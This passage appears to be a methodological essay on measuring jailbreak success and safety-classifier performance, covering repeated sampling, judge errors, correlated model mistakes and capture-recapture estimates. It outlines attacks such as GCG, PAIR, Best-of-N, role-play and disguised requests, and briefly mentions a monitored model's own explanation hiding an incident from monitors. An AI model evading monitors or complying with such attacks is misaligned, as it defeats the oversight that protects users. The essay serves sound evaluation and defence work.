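Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request at each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because the successes were spread over more requests. In an extreme case, 20 of 100 requests might always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never, while at a high temperature every request succeeds 20% of the time. With one try, the success rate would be 20% at both temperatures,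 but with 49 tries, the share of requests with at least one success would be 20% at the low temperature and almost 100% at the high one.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks succeed more often than repeating the unmodified request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a request as met if any of about 50 tries worked, but they tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%.

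The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% is no guide to how current models behave. The result matters for measurement because a new jailbreak's success can be credited to its design only if it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never complied but the judge wrongly flagged 1% of its replies, 50 tries per request would produce a false "success" on about 40% of requests, and 392 tries would produce one on 98%. The 83% may be too high for this reason, because it comes from an automated judge and from replies generated at an unusually high temperature.

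### Requests that aren't harmful

Some of the 160 requests also seem harmless, such as "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" This could explain why Chu and colleagues measured success rates from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B with a single try and no jailbreak, though the models may also have been very unsafe.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models failed to enforce OpenAI's rule on such requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden and didn't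 ask it to do so.

Giving two models the same flawed requests ranks them partly by how willing they are to answer legitimate questions, so the comparison is still unsound. Comparing categories of harm is even less reliable. Requests about hate speech might succeed much less often than those about adult content simply because of how they were written. Comparing categories makes more sense if the requests are a random sample of what real users ask, since the rates then describe how often the model complies with each kind of harmful request in practice.

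### A judge that errs differently on each system

The judge can make measured attack success rates differ even when the goals, attempts and settings are identical. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured success rate is 46% on the first system and 60% on the second.

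The error rates behind these figures follow from two equations, which hold when half of the attempts succeed. Accuracy is the average of recall and (1 − false positive rate), so an accuracy of 80% means that recall is 60 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. The measured success rate is the average of recall and the false positive rate, so these add up to 92% for the first system and 120% for the second.

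| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and raises more false alarms on system B. Running more attacks would only make the false difference of 14 points look more certain.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, who developed one of the jailbreaks in Chu's comparison, noticed that their judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also published success rates from two judges that ranked Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. The rates were 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

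The replies' style can cause differences of this kind. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' original labels, and at least 99% of their verdicts matched those on the original replies. The judges were less consistent:

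| Judge | Miss rate, original replies | Miss rate, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, is 12 of the 50 harmful replies, so its exact size is uncertain. Bullet points, by contrast, made all four judges slightly more accurate. Eiras and colleagues also show that deliberate attempts to mislead a judge can cause far more errors than a change of style.

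This matters for comparing attacks because some, such as role-play, naturally produce stories. Suppose a role-play attack and a plain one both succeed half the time. With the error rates from this experiment, the HarmBench classifier would give the plain attack a success rate of 55% and the role-play attack 39%.

### Judges that apply different definitions

Some disagreements between judges are about what harm means. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five gave their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the judge.

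The team then ran eight judges on identical replies from two older open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of them also labelled all 1,040 replies to the GCG attack by hand, including those that every judge had rejected, so this experiment can reveal misses. The human labels and two of the judges gave these success rates:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
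| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looks like the more robust model under the HarmBench classifier and the less robust one under OpenAI Moderation, but the human labels show little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones involving fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that human labellers did not count as successes, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or other weapons. The difference in HarmBench results between the two models could be due to chance after Wan and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made. The other six judges put the models within one point of each other.

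The overall agreement rate overstates how well the judges agree on successful attacks. All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, or 89%, but nearly all of those were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human labeller found.

Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether the model did what the request asked and judging whether its reply could cause harm. A model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke has complied, but the joke is unlikely to deceive anyone. The simplest judge in the experiment looks only for refusal phrases, so it counts the joke as a success. The choice of threshold also affects what counts as a success. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a rating of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

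The human labels also depend on how success is defined and, in this case, on one person's judgement, so another labeller might have counted somewhat more or fewer successes. At least one ranking didn't depend on the choice of judge. An attack that alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals had a much higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

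### How accurate judges are on attacked models

Developers usually test a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless replies, while attacks often produce stranger text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers tested judges on the output of attacks. They took 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and sent them to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

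- direct prompting, which sends the request unchanged;
- GCG;
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to improve the attack;
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request;
- Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

A classifier called StrongREJECT first scored every reply, and people labelled only those it scored as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question test labelled another 4,272. The labellers rated replies from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged attempted compliance, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run.

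Only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies were harmful by this standard, so about 78% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false. The paper's March 2026 text appears to swap the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful replies and 22% for the harmless ones. It also gives the total once as 6,442, although the parts add up to 6,642. It would be worth checking for a corrected version before quoting these figures.

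The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, chosen to include equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack. Many of the judges did little better than guessing, and their accuracy varied with both the model and the attack. With direct prompting, for example, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

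Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. When GCG was used to attack Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 64% of the time. For the version of GCG that uses a judge's score, it did so only 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The "coin flip" in the title is partly a result of how the researchers chose the replies. StrongREJECT had flagged all of them, so any judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would be exactly 50% accurate on a set that is half harmful. The same judge could do much better on a whole exercise, where most replies are obvious refusals. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are as hard as those in the test. A judge that gets half of the hard ones and 99% of the others right is 98.5% accurate overall. The finding is still serious, because a success rate depends on the replies that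 judges flag, but it doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies.

To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiply each reported success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. But the correction leaves out half of the problem, since:

true success rate = judged success rate × precision ÷ recall

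Multiplying by precision alone assumes that the judge misses no successful attacks. If the judge counts 40% of attempts as successes and its precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 20%, but if its recall is 60%, the true rate is 33%. The researchers chose not to label the replies that StrongREJECT had classified as safe, because attacks such as Best-of-N produce huge numbers of refusals and labelling those would have used up the budget. They therefore couldn't measure recall, so their corrected figures are closer to minimums than to estimates. An attack whose successes StrongREJECT tends to miss would look weaker than it is.

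The correction may also understate the success rate of attacks with many tries. If a judge flags ten replies to the same request and each has an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. That chance would be lower if the judge tended to repeat the same mistake across replies. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting it as a success.

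### Looking for missed successes

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives an idea of how many successes a judge can miss. It tests how well leading models resist jailbreaks in five areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-5.4-mini gave it high enough scores for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Requiring all three reduces false alarms but makes the judge miss more successes.

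The team labelled 600 attempts by hand to check the judge. Of these, 400 were on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, spread over the five areas and split about evenly between attempts the judge had marked as successes and as failures. In the whole sample, the judge marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. The miss rate was similar for the two models, at 23.0% for Grok and 24.7% for Gemini, but varied by area, from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33.3% for biology.

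These miss rates come from raw counts, so they apply only to a sample with this even split between judged successes and judged failures. On Grok and Gemini, the judge counted 194 attempts as successes, of which 188 were real, and 206 as failures, of which 58 (28%) were successes. If those shares held in an exercise where the judge counted only 100 of 1,000 attempts as successes, it would find about 97 real successes and miss about 253. It would therefore miss 72% of the successes, and the true success rate would be 35% instead of 10%. The judge would probably miss a smaller share if most of the judged failures were plain refusals, but an analyst can't assume that the miss rate would stay at 23.6%.

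The judge's misses can also distort comparisons between areas. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in an area. If the judge misses a third of the successes in biology, a jailbreak that always works would score about 67% on average, which is below the threshold. A random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models on the leaderboard. The models' safeguards may well be stronger in biology, but the judge's misses could also contribute. The misses can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-designed jailbreaks passed the 75% threshold in biology on Grok 4.3.

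The other 200 labelled attempts were random samples, 100 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 on GPT-5.5. None had succeeded, so the judge's miss rate on these models is unknown. By the rule of three, the true success rate on attempts like these could be as high as 3%. The labels also cover mostly older models. The leaderboard compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Gemini was in the labelled sample.

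Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the relative results. Their argument is convincing for the largest difference, since the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The search found 18 for Gemini, but its ranking relative to Grok 4.5 is less certain because nobody measured the judge's errors on Grok 4.5.

Human labels need checking too. The team relabelled the 84 attempts on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed, without showing reviewers either verdict, and reversed 18 of the human labels. These included all five GPT-5.5 attempts that the first labeller had marked as successes and the judge had marked as failures. However, reviewing only the disagreements can make the judge look better but not worse, because any mistakes it shared with the first labeller go uncorrected.

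Judges can also err mainly by counting failed attacks as successes. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests a defence for AI agents, researchers inspected equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures from each of two judges. Their labels matched the judges' in 94% and 98% of cases, and every error was a judged success where the attack hadn't had the required effect. The paper warns that this doesn't prove that the judges never miss a successful attack. FAR.AI's judge missed many successes while these judges overcounted them, so a team can't infer the direction of its own judge's errors from someone else's test.

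### Proving that a flaw exists

Much of red teaming doesn't need a valid success rate. If one jailbreak gets a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, the developer has something to fix, whether the attack works 2% or 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues call such results an "existence proof" and criticise only rates that people might compare. Timm and colleagues similarly say that any universal jailbreak in such a dangerous area calls for better safeguards.

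The reply works for a claim that a flaw exists, provided a person has confirmed the harmful output, but not for a claim that one model is safer than another or that an update has halved the risk. Failing to find a jailbreak in 1,000 attempts is also weak evidence that an attacker who tries other methods or makes a million attempts would fail.

### Making a defensible comparison

A team that wants to compare two systems, or two attacks, can take these steps:

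1. Write down what counts as success before anyone labels a reply, including whether the reply has to be capable of causing harm.
2. Use the same goals for both, and remove any that a model could meet without breaking the policy.
3. Allow the same number of attempts per goal under the same settings, and give the unmodified requests that many attempts too.
4. Run the same judge over every reply, with the same prompt and threshold.
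5. For each combination of system and attack, draw one random sample from the judged successes and another from the judged failures. Have people label both without knowing the judge's verdict or which system wrote the reply.
6. Calculate the true rate for each combination:

true success rate = share judged successes × share of those confirmed + share judged failures × share of those overturned

The earlier example of a judge that is 80% accurate on two systems would come out like this, with 1,000 attempts on each:

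| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged successes | 460 | 600 |
| Confirmed, out of 200 labelled | 165 | 150 |
| Judged failures | 540 | 400 |
| Overturned, out of 200 labelled | 44 | 25 |
| Estimated true success rate | 50% | 50% |

The false difference of 14 points disappears. With 800 labels in all, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the team couldn't distinguish a true gap of 3 points from no gap. The margin is wider if the 1,000 attempts are ten tries at each of 100 goals, because tries at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together.

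Researchers often can't correct published results in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

Ranking two systems takes the most labelling when both resist most attacks. Suppose the judge finds ten successes in 1,000 attempts on one system and five on the other, and human labellers confirm them all. If the labellers then check 200 attempts that the judge marked as failures on each system and find no missed successes, each system could still have about 15 missed successes per 1,000 attempts. The team could say that both systems resist these attacks well, but it would have to label several thousand more judged failures to rank them.

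## Measuring a risk with the classifier built to catch it

A company that blocks violations with a classifier can easily run the same classifier over its stored log to measure how much misuse remains. This measurement is circular, because anything that helps a violation get past the classifier also keeps it out of the count. The company can't tell from the count whether the log contains few violations or many that the classifier missed.

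### Harms outside the definition

A count of a classifier's flags relies on the same definition of harm as the classifier. Suppose the policy in the running example covers instructions for self-harm but not encouragement of extreme dieting, which appears in 500 conversations. The company reports that 0.1% of conversations are harmful, when 0.15% are. Correcting for error rates doesn't help, because the experts who label the gold set follow the same policy and mark the dieting conversations as harmless. The classifier could have perfect recall on the gold set and still miss all 500.

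The definition of harm a classifier applies can more than double a count. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had language models rate comments under news articles. Anthropic's Haiku flagged 22.3% of 1.25 million comments as toxic, and a Qwen model flagged 57.0% of the same comments. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for a classifier's measured error rates, brings both figures to about 7.6%. They agree because the paper measured both models' error rates against the same human labels. The correction therefore replaces each model's definition with the labellers', and it can't reveal harms that the labellers' definition leaves out.

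Moderation classifiers also learn the particular standards of the people who labelled their training data, as Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) point out in *Like trainer, like bot?*. Markov and colleagues warn that settling labels by simple majority can mute the opinions of marginalised groups. If the same labellers prepare the gold set, it will share the classifier's blind spots.

Classifiers can badly undercount even a harm that the policy names. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that safety classifiers averaged an F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation on test content for Instagram. Their precision was well above their recall across the benchmark, so missed cases probably explain much of the low score. A chart of these classifiers' flags would understate how common identity misrepresentation was relative to hate speech.

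### When violators adapt

Suppose that prevalence in the running example doubles to 0.2%, but violators have learned to avoid detection and recall falls from 90% to 40%. The measured rate becomes:

0.4 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998 = 1.078%

The rate was 1.089% before, so the company sees a slight improvement even though missed violations rise from 100 to 1,200. Confirmed violations fall from 900 to 800. If an analyst corrects the new rate using the old error rates, estimated prevalence falls from 0.1% to 0.088%.

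Violators can adapt without seeing scores, because a blocked reply or a banned account shows them that an approach has failed. Access to the classifier makes this easier. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that adversaries could study a safety classifier's decision boundaries to get better at evading it. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 such classifiers and found that one way of disguising requests reduced the F1 scores of two leading models to 35% and 30% on the final responses. The test did not measure how many real users disguise their requests.

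Recall can also fall when nobody learns anything, because bans remove the violators whom the classifier recognises. Suppose 1,000 accounts each commit one violation a month. The classifier catches 900 of them, the company bans those accounts, and 900 similar newcomers replace them. If it always misses the 100 remaining accounts and catches 90% of newcomers, the next months look like this:

| Month | Violations | Caught | Missed | Recall |
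|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 810 | 190 | 81% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 729 | 271 | 73% |

The company would see confirmed violations fall by 19% in two months and might conclude that its bans were deterring people. Deterrence would produce the same figures, so the company needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the classifier to find out whether deterrence caused the fall.

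### Retraining on confirmed flags

A classifier retrained on its own confirmed flags learns most about the violations it already finds. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add the crimes they discover to those records.

In the model, one officer covers two districts. An urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The goal is for the officer to divide their time between the districts in proportion to the crime in each.

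If both districts have the same crime rate, the urn settles at an even split only by luck. Its final mix depends on the starting balls and on chance, because the officer learns nothing about the unvisited district. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all of the time in the district with the 11% rate.

Including crimes reported by residents weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues used figures for two areas of Oakland where the correct split would send 61% of police to the first. Their simulation sent 100% there when it used only crimes that officers discovered. When reports count as much as discoveries, the paper's formula gives about 66%. That result optimistically assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

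The remedy is to give less weight to incidents that police discover in places they visit more often. If officers visit one of two districts 90% of the time, the system keeps only 10% of the incidents they discover there and 90% of those they discover in the other. Pinterest's prevalence estimates use a similar weighting.

In moderation, types of violation correspond to districts and reviewers to the officer. The comparison isn't exact, because a classifier scores every record and may learn something from one type that helps it recognise another. It is therefore less likely to lose sight of a type completely. But its training data can still drift away from the true mix. Suppose the 1,000 violations consist of 800 familiar ones, of which the classifier catches 98%, and 200 new ones, of which it catches 58%:

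| | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 800 | 200 |
| Confirmed flags | 784 | 116 |
| Missed | 16 | 84 |
| Share of all violations | 80% | 20% |
| Share of confirmed flags | 87% | 13% |

New-style violations are underrepresented in the confirmed flags. The problem is worse if engineers label every unflagged record harmless, because the training data would then contain 116 new-style violations labelled correctly and 84 labelled incorrectly. The retrained classifier might miss more of these violations, which would leave even fewer correct examples in the next round of training data.

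Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, analyse this loop for a platform where reviewers see only the posts that an algorithm selects, and their verdicts train the algorithm. They show that selecting posts only to improve the immediate decision isn't enough, because a verdict on an unfamiliar kind of post also improves later decisions. Their algorithm also sends reviewers some uncertain posts in order to learn from the verdicts. It allows only one such post to wait at a time, so that these reviews don't use up the team's capacity. This worked better in simulations, but the paper has no results from a live platform.

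Consistent with this pattern, Piet and colleagues warn that their self-retrained jailbreak detector fails on completely new attacks. However, they tested it on archived jailbreaks, so their results don't show how quickly a deployed classifier would deteriorate.

An audit before retraining can remove wrong labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that reuses its past decisions as precedents. Logged cases stay in a temporary store until people have checked a sample against the current policy, and batches with too little agreement stay there for correction. The first set of cases needed more than 95% agreement between human labels. However, when violations are rare, a plain agreement rate is a weak test for the same reason that plain accuracy is.

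Automated red teaming can create the same loop. If one model writes attacks and the classifier picks out the harmful replies for its own training, it selects only examples it can already recognise. People can break the loop by checking replies the classifier marked as safe, but most of those will be ordinary refusals.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies can check a classifier with a second model, but the check is of little use if both make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared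 with 13% for random choice.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The fact that a judge comes from a different company is therefore poor evidence that it is independent.

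Kim and colleagues also used individual models to judge the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This effect was particularly strong for models from the same company. Each judge also underrated more accurate models because it marked down their correct answers when its own were wrong.

Exam questions differ from safety decisions, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found shared errors on safety data too. They had models choose the better of two replies in 300 pairs from a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 71% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly:

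panel size ÷ (1 + (panel size − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.60), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

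Jailbreak judges also share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were right on 51% to 59% of all replies, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong. For some harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

To see what this does to a measurement, suppose a judge with 90% recall checks the classifier in the running example, and people remove the judge's false alarms. The company treats the violations found by the judge as the full list and calculates what share of them the classifier caught:

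| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's 900 finds that the judge also finds | 810 | 864 |
| Classifier's 100 misses that the judge finds | 90 | 36 |
| Apparent recall of the classifier | 90% | 96% |

With correlated errors, 64 of the classifier's misses remain hidden instead of 10. The 0.60 comes from a different task, so the correlation between a company's classifier and its judge could be higher or lower. The company can measure it only with reliable human labels.

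Training data can be another source of shared errors. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language-model judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself, a closely related model or one in the same family. If a company uses one model to write a classifier's training examples and a relative of that model to audit the results, the audit may be biased in the same way. Related models may also accept the same explanation, which is a risk when a monitor is built on a model similar to the one it checks. Some of Anthropic's monitors accepted the monitored model's account of its situation, which shows how such an explanation can hide an incident.

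### Test cases that become training data

Red-team cases that a classifier missed are among the best examples for retraining it, but they can't be used to test it after that. Suppose a red team collects 200 successful attacks and the classifier detects 140 of them, or 70%. The company trains the classifier on all 200, and it then detects 196, or 98%. This shows that the classifier has learned those cases. If it detects 150 of 200 attacks that the team writes later, its recall on new attacks has risen only to 75%.

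Holding back a random half of the cases may not solve the problem. If the 200 attacks come from 20 templates, each applied to ten harmful requests, a random split will almost always put versions of every template in both halves, so the classifier can pass the test by recognising templates it was trained on. Holding back whole templates, or all attacks after a certain date, makes the test harder and more realistic.

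A test set also becomes less reliable when engineers use it to choose between classifiers. If they try 30 versions and keep the one with the best score, part of its lead is luck, even if none of the versions trained on the test cases. Public datasets are also a risk because developers may have used them already. *"You" Is Not Toxic* marks which of its classifiers had trained on labels from the dataset it used for testing, so readers can treat those results with more caution.

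*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed test sets are useful for comparing systems, but argues that a red-team program should also discover new failures. So it scores how much each finding differs from the starting examples, public benchmarks and known kinds of attack. A company can do both by keeping one sealed set for comparisons over time and adding fresh cases for every major test. Once it has published the results, it can release the fresh cases for training.

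### What the classifier can still do

Circularity makes a classifier's count of violations unreliable, but the classifier can still help decide what people should read. In the running example, 8.3% of flagged conversations are violations, compared with 0.01% of unflagged ones. A person decides whether each flagged record is a violation, so the classifier's blind spots don't invalidate the confirmed cases. The classifier's scores can also guide sampling without biasing the result, as in Pinterest's prevalence estimates.

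Confirmed flags also give a lower limit on the number of violations. The 900 confirmed conversations show that at least 0.09% of the log violated the policy, however many violations the classifier missed. This disproves any claim that the rate is below 0.05%. But reviewer mistakes can make the limit too high. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the 9,990 false flags, the count would include about 100 conversations that didn't violate the policy.

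Confirmed violations are only a lower limit on the true number, so comparing two months' counts doesn't establish a trend. If confirmed violations fall from 900 to 800, the true number could have fallen from 1,000 to 850 or risen from 1,000 to 2,000. The company can't tell which happened without evidence about what the classifier misses.

### Planting test cases

A company can test its whole process, and not only a single search or team of reviewers, by planting known violations in a log before the classifier runs. The share of these that reviewers confirm at the end is the recall of the whole process. The company has to remove the planted cases before it calculates prevalence or retrains the classifier.

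If the process finds 84 of 100 planted cases, its recall on such cases is 84%, give or take 7 percentage points. But that range covers only chance, and a bigger problem is whether the planted cases resemble real ones. Suppose the process catches 95% of role-play attacks and 40% of coded requests:

| | Role-play | Coded | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Real violations | 40% | 60% | 62% |

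Planting more cases with the same mix would make the 84% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 62%. So the company should report recall for each type of attack and update the mix as it learns about real attacks. It still can't plant types that nobody on its staff has thought of.

The source of the planted text matters too. Staff who know the policy may write unusually clear violations, and many language models refuse to write harmful text, which is why *UniGuard* used an uncensored model to produce its unsafe training examples. If a company uses the same model to write training examples and planted cases, the classifier may recognise the model's style instead of the harm. Disguised copies of real violations avoid this problem, but they mostly come from violations already found.

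### A judge of different origin

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models reduced shared errors more than mixing models from different companies did. On a general test set, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a leading model and a smaller open-weight one. On the safety data, the majority vote of six leading models was right 67% of the time. Adding five open-weight models raised this to 71%, even though each was less accurate on its own.

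That suggests using an unrelated, weaker model as a second judge, but its mistakes limit what it can do alone. In the running example, a judge with a false positive rate of 5% would flag almost 50,000 harmless conversations. It is more useful for finding disagreements with the original classifier that people can then examine, as when Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with its existing classifiers.

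Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges' accuracy and their shared errors. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating error rates for each pair of judge and evaluated model. When violations are rare, the labelled set must include records that neither the classifier nor the judge selected, so it will probably need to be larger than Hossain and colleagues suggest.

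### User reports

User complaints can reveal harm that a company's definition leaves out, because users complain about whatever bothered them. The company loses this information if its form makes users choose from the classifier's categories, or if its reviewers reject every complaint that doesn't fit the policy. In the dieting example, reviewers who follow the policy would close all the complaints as unfounded. The company could still find the gap if it kept the text of the complaints and grouped the rejected ones by topic.

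User reports are less useful for counting harms. Dobi and colleagues note that many harms go unreported, that some users don't report content they went looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports for reliable monitoring. All three problems apply to conversations with an AI system. A person who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions won't report the answer, and usually nobody else sees it.

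### Estimating the total from two detectors

The overlap between the cases a classifier finds and the cases users report can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch and tag some animals, release them and later catch a second group. If every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second group should match the share of the whole population caught the first time.

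Suppose reviewers confirm 900 of the classifier's finds and 200 user reports, and 180 violations appear in both lists. The classifier found 90% of the reported violations. If it also found 90% of all violations, the total is:

900 × 200 ÷ 180 = 1,000

This estimate is correct only if the two detectors are independent, which means that a violation the classifier catches is no more or less likely to appear in a report than one it misses. If users report mainly obvious cases, the classifier will catch more of them. With an overlap of 198, the method gives a very different result:

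| | Independent reports | Mainly obvious cases |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the classifier | 900 | 900 |
| Reported by users | 200 | 200 |
| Found by both | 180 | 198 |
| Estimated violations | 1,000 | 909 |
| Estimated classifier misses | 100 | 9 |
| Apparent recall | 90% | 99% |

The classifier has still missed 100 violations, but the estimate now omits 91 of them. A confidence interval would not reveal the error, since in the second column it would run from about 901 to 933, which excludes the true total of 1,000.

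Public health researchers face the same problem when they compare disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe or chronic cases. If those cases are also more likely to appear in laboratory records, the estimated total number of cases will be too low and the registers will look more complete than they are.

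The estimate can also be too high if a live classifier removes posts before anyone can report them, because most reports will then be about posts it missed. With an overlap of only 100, the formula would give 1,800 violations instead of 1,000. Analysts should therefore compare detectors only on records available to both.

More detectors can help reveal dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three. But the third has to add new information. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, researchers found that all their data sources were dependent on one another, so they had to model the connections. A language-model judge that shares the classifier's blind spots would add little as a third detector.

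Analysts can merge detectors that depend heavily on each other. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two sets of official records before comparing them with church records of deaths. In moderation, analysts could treat the classifier and a related judge as one detector and user reports as the other. This avoids assuming that the classifier and the judge are independent, but it doesn't correct for users who report only obvious cases.

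The most reliable solution is to replace one detector with a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls this an "anchor stream". Because chance alone determines which records enter the sample, it is independent of the classifier however biased the classifier may be. The estimate then becomes:

total violations = confirmed flags + missed violations in the sample ÷ share of the log sampled

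If people read a random tenth of the running example's log, or 100,000 conversations, and find ten violations that the classifier missed, the estimated total is 900 + 10 ÷ 0.1, or 1,000, give or take about 60. The 200 user reports, 180 of which overlap with the classifier's catches, give a slightly narrower range of about 960 to 1,050 for much less work. But that range is valid only if users aren't more likely to report violations that are easy for the classifier to catch.
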